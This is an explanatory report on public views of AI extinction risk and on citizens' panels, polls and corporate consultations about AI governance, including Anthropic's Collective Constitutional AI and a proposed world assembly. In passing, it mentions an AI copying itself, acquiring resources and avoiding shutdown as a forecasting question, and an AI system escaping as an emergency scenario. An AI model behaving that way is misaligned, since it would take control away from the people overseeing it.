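Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at the university, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that AI systems trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

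For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the event. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

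| Previous familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had heard nothing about the subject.)

The drop among experts came from only two people. The pattern among everyone else is clearer, and it makes sense that an argument would affect people most when they have not heard it before. But the averages are imprecise, because participants chose a range and Kestin and Soares counted each person at its midpoint. Someone who moved from 59 to 61 percent would have crossed into the next range and counted as a rise of 20 points.

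There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with a blunt title. Before the talk, their typical estimate was already about ten times the median of 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after listening for an hour. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and if unpersuaded listeners were more likely to leave early, the rise is exaggerated. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. They were also the two people on stage, and Soares heads an institute that wants a treaty to halt the research.

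They call the conversation two-sided. Kestin did raise real objections, but Soares answered them all, and no sceptic was there to reply. In a study of about 570 people by AI Impacts, an American research group, counterarguments by contrast more often lowered estimates of the risk. The Harvard audience would probably have shifted its views less, or in the other direction, if a well-prepared opponent had taken part.

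King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had either a human manager or an algorithm assign tasks to more than 1,500 workers. Working for the algorithm affected the workers' job satisfaction but not their opinion of AI in government. Expert commentary did change that opinion, and the change was still there days later. Sceptics who read that AI could make decisions more accurate and consistent became more supportive, while people who read about racial bias became less supportive. The experiment dealt with welfare and policing rather than extinction, but it shows that people's views of AI may depend heavily on which expert they hear.

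### When both sides have already thought about it

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, tried a much longer exchange between 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants were specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were forecasters with good records on other questions. They read each other's arguments, debated them over several weeks, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

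Neither group changed its estimate much. By the end, the worried group gave a median probability of 20 percent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. One of the best questions they found for narrowing this gap was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the researchers expected the answer to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

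The exercise failed as persuasion, but it showed where the two groups disagreed. When the question covered a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon a disaster might come and what form it would take. A lay audience could learn something from this that it would not learn from hearing either side make its case. However, there were only 22 participants, and the institute had picked them because they disagreed, so the result is weak evidence of how ordinary people would respond to the same debate.

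### Does a message that mobilises also inform?

The main results of these experiments concern worry, support for policies and willingness to act, which are not the same as understanding. An average estimate of 57 percent is more accurate than one of 50 percent only if the true risk is high, and nobody knows whether it is. The Harvard newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after an hour with one speaker. That is a weak basis for confidence about a question on which specialists' estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

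The two goals may even conflict. Battiston and colleagues had some participants read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician about AI's effect on the economy. The balanced version said that the future was uncertain and described both gains and losses. It raised the share who wanted the government to act by 4 percentage points, but both it and the optimistic version reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Someone who has just learned that a question is uncertain may want the government to look into it without feeling ready to campaign.

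That is awkward for a research institute, which should describe uncertainty accurately. There is still some hope, because among the few people who actually signed a petition, 52 percent chose the balanced one and 36 percent the pessimistic one.

An institute could measure understanding at little extra cost. After the message, it could ask people to explain in a sentence how AI might cause a catastrophe, give the best reason for doubting it, and say whether experts agree about the probability. Battiston and colleagues found that only 24 percent of people knew that language models work by prediction, so public understanding could improve a lot.

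### Leading with jobs while worrying about extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking to the public about jobs and children to create demand for rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, but that most people don't respond this way. They state this strategy openly in a published paper, but a parent who sees an advertisement about children and chatbots is unlikely to have read it.

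This approach can reasonably be defended. Everyone who speaks in public has to put something first, and an institute can care sincerely about jobs as well as extinction. Some remedies also address both immediate harms and catastrophic risks. A law requiring companies to test their models and report accidents might protect a child from a harmful chatbot and also catch a model that could help someone build a weapon. In its first round, Engagious found that participants supported six measures, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

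But the remedies for job losses and for unsafe AI overlap only in part. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, people who had read the pessimistic statement about jobs were more likely to favour a tax on robots than those who had read the optimistic one. A robot tax would compensate workers without making any AI system safer. People who join a campaign because they are worried about jobs may reasonably leave it once they have won better pay or retraining.

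Honesty is a more serious concern. If an institute's staff believe that everyone might die, their audience would expect to be told. A supporter who finds out later may feel used, and may then doubt what the institute says about jobs as well. Rowe and Frewer similarly warned organisers about withholding information that the public later discovers.

It seems fair for an institute to choose the order of its arguments, as long as it does not hide its main reason for making them. It can open with jobs if it has something true and useful to say about them, then explain in the same leaflet that it is also worried about something much worse. The script that Engagious favoured does roughly this, and the firm found that starting with familiar problems helped people take the larger ones seriously. Being open about the larger worry may therefore harm a campaign less than its organisers fear.

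A simple experiment could test how mentioning extinction affects people's willingness to support an institute and their trust in it. Half the participants would get a leaflet about jobs, and the other half would get the same leaflet with an added sentence saying that the institute's greatest fear is human extinction. The researchers would count how many people in each group signed a petition. A month later, they would tell all the participants about the institute's main concern and ask how much they trusted the institute.

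## Citizen panels and public input on AI, 2016–2026

Most participants in the message experiments read alone for a few minutes. Members of a citizens' panel spend days on a subject, question specialists who disagree, and have to reach conclusions with people they have just met. People answer opinion polls without preparation. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five American polls from that year. Across the five, between 55 and 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but each pollster worded the question differently.

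Organized public dialogues on AI began around 2016, when the Royal Society commissioned a series in Britain on machine learning, the method behind most modern AI. Only 9 percent of people in an accompanying survey had heard the term "machine learning". Participants in the dialogues judged each use separately. They worried that machines might injure or replace them, make services impersonal, or restrict their choices.

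### How an AI panel works

Most organisers of AI panels follow a procedure close to that of the Danish consensus conferences. Outside advisers should check the briefing material for bias. Facilitators keep time and stop confident speakers from dominating, but don't give their own opinions. Members vote on their recommendations instead of having to agree on every word, and ideally the report records who disagreed and why. The sponsor should then reply publicly to each recommendation and explain any refusal.

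In 2019 a health research centre in Manchester and Britain's data protection regulator asked two juries of 18 people whether it mattered more for an AI system to be accurate or to explain its decisions, since a system that can explain them may be less accurate. Each jury met for five days. Most jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For hiring and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight, partly because a rejected applicant could use one to challenge the decision. The regulator was already writing guidance on the subject, which the juries' answers could inform.

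### Eleven people beside the Bletchley summit

Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, organised the People's Panel on AI during the week of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Its 11 members, chosen by lot in England, attended the AI Fringe, a programme of public talks in London, but not the summit itself. They discussed what they had heard with facilitators and presented their conclusions at the end of the week.

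The panel's members wanted a global body for AI that included citizens as well as governments and experts, a larger role for citizens in British decisions, and training for people whose jobs AI would change. The government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to reply.

The panel had only eleven members. If one person in ten holds a view, a random group of that size has a 31 percent chance of including nobody who holds it. The members also learned mostly from whoever was speaking at the Fringe, a weaker basis for judgement than witnesses chosen to cover the main disagreements. But the panel was cheap and quick, and it gave ordinary people a hearing in a week when ministers and company heads got most of the attention.

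### Larger panels in Europe and Taiwan

The European Commission's later Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience was much larger. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met for three sessions over three months and made 23 recommendations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, received the recommendations in person. The Commission said they would inform its work, but this does not commit it to adopting any.

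AI was one of about nine subjects, including media literacy, inequality and preparing for crises. If the three sessions contained 40 hours of discussion and members divided the time equally among the subjects, AI would have received less than four and a half hours. By comparison, the jurors in Manchester and Coventry had five days for one question.

Taiwan held a more focused assembly in 2024, on advertisements in which scammers used AI to impersonate well-known people. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, recalls that the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking for ideas, then chose 447 people to match the population. They deliberated online in groups of about ten. Members had to convince the rest of their group before an idea could go further, and an AI system helped run the discussion. Another Taiwanese AI model combined the proposals from the 44 groups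 into one package.

According to Tang, 85 percent of the assembly agreed with the package and the rest said they could live with it. Parties across the legislature backed new rules, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year. These figures come from the organiser, and the government was under pressure to act against fraud anyway. Still, the assembly answered a narrow question for a legislature that was ready to act, as the Cambridge citizens' board of 1976 had done for the city council.

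### How often panels discuss catastrophe

Organisers have mostly asked the public about AI already in use, including in scam advertisements and medicine. Britain's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, for example, included discussions with members of the public in its research for 2026. Panels that hear both sides of the argument about extinction from AI and then have to recommend a policy seem very rare.

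The People's Panel came close to the subject of long-term risk because of when it met. In another exercise, in 2023, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe. They used a wiki survey, in which people vote on statements and can add their own. Before the results were final, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published a conversation in which Tang said the main message was that people wanted good governance and more accountability from OpenAI to its users.

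Both groups seem to have cared most about who was in charge. Neither group decided whether a catastrophe was likely or whether to halt research, so it is unknown whether informed citizens support a ban on advanced AI.

A panel could contribute without settling the probability. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency, such as an AI system escaping, and set limits on what officials may do in one. It could also review afterwards whether they had acted legitimately. Both tasks depend on judgements about fairness and acceptable power that citizens can make well, and neither requires 100 people to meet during the emergency.

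### How Anthropic turned votes into training principles

Companies have also asked the public for advice, usually about how their products should behave. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles. During training, an AI model picks whichever of two possible answers better fits a principle, and Anthropic uses those choices as feedback for the model it is training.

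In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this with principles from the public, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI:

1. They recruited about 1,000 Americans who matched the population on age, sex, income and region, and screened out people who knew very little about AI.
2. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and added statements of their own. They produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.
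3. Software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and looked for statements that both groups supported.
4. Researchers removed duplicates and rewrote the remaining statements as instructions. A wish that AI should not say racist or sexist things, for example, became an instruction to choose the least racist or sexist response.
5. Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own.

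The score in the third step multiplies the shares of each group that agree with a statement. If 80 percent of participants belong to the first group, and 95 percent of that group but only 20 percent of the second agree with a statement, four in five participants agree overall but the score is only 0.19. A statement that 75 percent of both groups agree with scores 0.56. The method protects a minority from a large majority, but it also leaves out most of the questions on which people disagree.

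About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on balanced information and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias in nine social categories. Each statement received only about 34 votes on average, and the researchers' editing affected the result, so the model reflected an interpretation of what 1,000 Americans wanted.

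Anthropic had promised only an experiment and had not committed to using the principles in its products. In 2024 it used one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights, for Claude 3. But in January 2026 it published a new constitution. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who helps to design citizens' assemblies, points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it with advice from outside experts and the model itself. Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they used AI for and what they hoped to get from it, but this was customer research and gave them no decision to make.

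### OpenAI's grants and the Stanford forums

Around the same time, OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Tang that the company was considering how far a broader group of people could decide AI policy, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. In May 2023 OpenAI announced its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. The company chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to test a way of consulting people. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not be binding.

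Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company of OpenAI's reach could support. It did have some effect, as OpenAI set up a team to continue the work. In 2025 the company asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers and changed some of its rules for model behaviour where they disagreed with its choices, though it still decided which changes to accept.

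Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses a method called deliberative polling. Participants answer a survey, read balanced material, talk in small groups, question experts, and answer the same survey again. Organisers then compare them with a control group that takes no part. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in Meta's virtual reality service. Two smaller forums on AI chatbots, in 2023 and 2024, covered topics such as cultural sensitivity and how long a chatbot should keep personal data.

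Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, regards deliberative polls as little more than interactive surveys, because participants cannot write proposals together. This is a limitation, especially when a company has written all the options. But deliberative polls can include far more people than a consensus conference, and participants don't have to agree on a common text.

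Several companies later ran the forums jointly to ask the public how to design AI. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), who worked on the forums at Meta, sees this as progress towards involving the public regularly.

| Exercise | Company's commitment | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI | To train and study an experimental model | One principle used in Claude 3; an internal team wrote the 2026 constitution |
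| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs | To fund and study ten methods | A new team, and some changes to model rules in 2025 |
| Meta's forums with Stanford | To consider the results | More forums, including one with other companies |

### Legitimacy without power

Critics suspect that such exercises make a company look democratic while its executives still make every decision. In 2020, the social scientist Mona Sloane and her colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in AI. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam give a similar warning in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. They studied official websites in the United States and Singapore and concluded that online platforms can attract plenty of activity but give people no real influence unless an institution has committed to using the results.

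Supporters reply that panels have benefits besides influence. Landemore cites the less biased model as evidence that public input can improve a product. Rose argues that consultation rebuilds trust, citing Taiwan, where trust in the government rose from 9 percent in 2014 to 70 percent in 2020 as Tang's methods spread. That is weak evidence for panels, because the government also changed hands during that period and handled the start of the Covid-19 pandemic well.

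The critics are right about the most important decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta asked people how a chatbot should answer or how a platform should treat its users. None of the exercises let participants decide whether the company should train a more powerful model, release a risky one or weaken a safety promise.

A company could choose to give up some power. Meta, for example, has agreed to obey the rulings of its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who can overrule the company on individual posts. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) offers a framework for judging how democratic an AI decision-making process is. A modest but useful first step would be for the company to name the open decision before a panel meets, say what result would change it, and promise a reply by a certain date.

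### AI as secretary and mediator

Panels are expensive partly because people have to run every table and read every comment. AI can now do some of that work. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), a German foundation, describes 50 cases from 22 countries in which organisers used AI for tasks such as translation, moderation and sorting comments. In Cambridge, England, an AI tool halved the time officials needed to analyse written consultation replies. A Finnish public agency gathered the views of more than 18,000 people on Polis, the platform Anthropic had also used.

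Sorting thousands of comments by hand is slow and involves judgement, so the method AI is replacing is imperfect. A summary could leave out an unusual objection without anyone noticing. Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing the original comments and letting participants correct the summary.

Google DeepMind built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several possible group statements, predicted how each person would rank them, and selected the one with the broadest predicted appeal. Participants then criticised that statement, and the system revised it. In results published in *Science* in 2024, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants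 never spoke to one another, so they could agree on a statement without getting to know anyone who disagreed with them.

The British think tank Demos is studying whether technology weakens personal contact. Its paper *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial on social care in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents answered a question online, and 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough, met for three online sessions. Some of the discussion was audio only, to encourage shy people to speak more freely, but this made little difference, and several members said they would rather have seen one another.

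### Agents that speak for citizens

An AI agent can also take a person's place in the discussion. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with 746 people, who had to divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Each person tried three methods. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other citizens. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone.

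Most people preferred taking part themselves, and they liked the single model least. The agents closed 68 percent of the gap between the single model and direct discussion on satisfaction, and 82 percent on fairness. But participants did not discuss the budget with other people under any of the three methods, so the study cannot show how agents compare with a real citizens' panel. People also changed their own views more when they took part directly, which matters because learning is one of the main benefits of a panel.

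Before involving people, the researchers ran almost 6,000 discussions entirely between agents, each representing an invented person. Agents had more influence over the final budget if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later or used Claude as the underlying model also had more influence. A citizen who knows how to instruct an agent could therefore have more influence than one who doesn't.

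The researchers had also asked agents to write rules for AI swarms, large groups of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. The agents agreed in the earliest possible round of every discussion. Real people would probably have taken longer to agree, and a sponsor could mistake quick agreement between simulated citizens for public consent.

In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's series, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object to replacing real participation with simulations. A simulated citizen will not have to live with the decision and cannot complain about it afterwards. It may also be inaccurate. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards their model's leanings during a debate. These objections apply most strongly to simulations of invented people. An agent acting on a real person's instructions is more like a lawyer,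 provided the person can check what it said and overrule it. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

Weinberg (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to oversee AI-assisted deliberation. A ministry that cannot check how a model summarized a discussion has to trust the company that built the model, which is a particular problem when the discussion is about that company.

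### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Campaigners also want citizens to take part in international decisions. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026. According to Mail.ru's *Эксперты ООН видят угрозу в сосредоточении разработок ИИ в нескольких странах*, the experts warned in their first report that a few countries and companies controlled most AI development, and that many poorer countries had little part in discussing the rules.

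The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporting organisations, wants community assemblies and global panels to be a regular part of such negotiations. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, which ran the 2023 People's Panel. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had already listed several formats, including local dialogues that feed into a global report, large-scale online discussion, and a body that pays existing citizens' assemblies to take up questions about AI. The last would avoid the cost of setting up new assemblies. For example, a standing assembly on climate could examine AI's energy use.

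The campaign launched a policy paper during the Geneva meeting, and on 31 July it published recommendations for including citizens in the next meeting. In September it held workshops to design a guide for local assemblies. It was therefore still asking the UN for a formal role, and no government had promised to follow the assemblies' decisions. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly that could discuss AI, but the assembly's organisers were starting with climate change.

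### A world assembly to set the pace of AI

Landemore wants a global assembly to have far more influence. She first proposed one with Sorota and Tang in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI* (2023). By August 2026 she feared there might not be time to build it first, so she suggested that AI companies begin by consulting their hundreds of millions of users and produce a draft set of global principles within months. People would then debate and correct the draft online, and national assemblies and a world assembly could later replace it.

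*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a September essay by Landemore and Tang (2026), discusses how fast companies should develop the most powerful systems. It appeared just after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. Landemore and Tang argue that companies and governments are in a "stag hunt". Hunters who stay together catch a stag, which feeds everyone well, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who loses confidence in the others will settle for a hare.

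That confidence can be fragile. In a hypothetical case with six companies, a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each, racing is worth 4, and slowing down while any other company races is worth nothing. A company should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that all five rivals will too. If it is 90 percent confident in each rival, and their decisions are independent, that chance is 59 percent. At 80 percent confidence in each, the chance is 33 percent, and the company should race.

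Landemore and Tang want outside evaluators to check what companies are doing, and a witness that all sides can trust. They doubt that evaluators can reassure a rival if companies hire the evaluators and set the safety thresholds. They think an assembly that represented humanity and was independent of both companies and governments would be more credible.

Selecting members whom all governments trusted would be difficult. If 100 seats matched the world's population, about 18 would go to people from India, 17 to people from China and four to Americans. The US government might refuse to let such a body restrain American companies, while members from authoritarian countries might be afraid to contradict their governments. Giving the leading AI countries more seats would make them more likely to agree but weaken the body's claim to represent humanity. A lottery can at least be carried out in many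 countries. Organisers of a 2021 climate assembly chose 100 locations at random, weighted by population, and asked local groups to recruit candidates nearby.

The members would also depend on specialists for evidence. Companies hold most of the information about their unreleased models, and some of it could help an attacker. Members would need good translation, evaluators with access to the models, and witnesses who disagreed with one another about the danger. Even then, they would be judging the evaluators' work rather than checking the systems themselves.

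An assembly is too slow to approve each new model. The European panel's sessions alone took three months, and Amodei has since suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful model to build the next one. An assembly could instead decide in advance what evidence a company must produce before continuing, and leave evaluators to apply that rule.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. In August Landemore compared a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite although no court can enforce it. She suggested that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable deals on computer chips. That threat would mean little to the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a narrower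 plan with a clearer means of enforcement. One hundred people chosen by lot would select constitutions for AI models, and the American government would use its purchasing power to make companies follow them.

The comparison with a stag hunt may also be too hopeful. Landemore and Tang assume that everyone would prefer a shared slowdown to winning alone. According to Hendrix, President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this has a reason to go faster when it learns that its rivals have slowed down. An assembly could then help only by changing what the government wanted, or what its voters would tolerate.

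Holding companies to a citizen panel's recommendations would take organisations that last longer than the panel. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises researchers for concentrating on random selection and deliberation, and argues that they should study the lasting groups in which people act together politically. Panel members go home after a few weekends, so if a company ignores their recommendations the following year, a union, party or campaign group has to remember what they asked for and make sure the company faces consequences for refusing.
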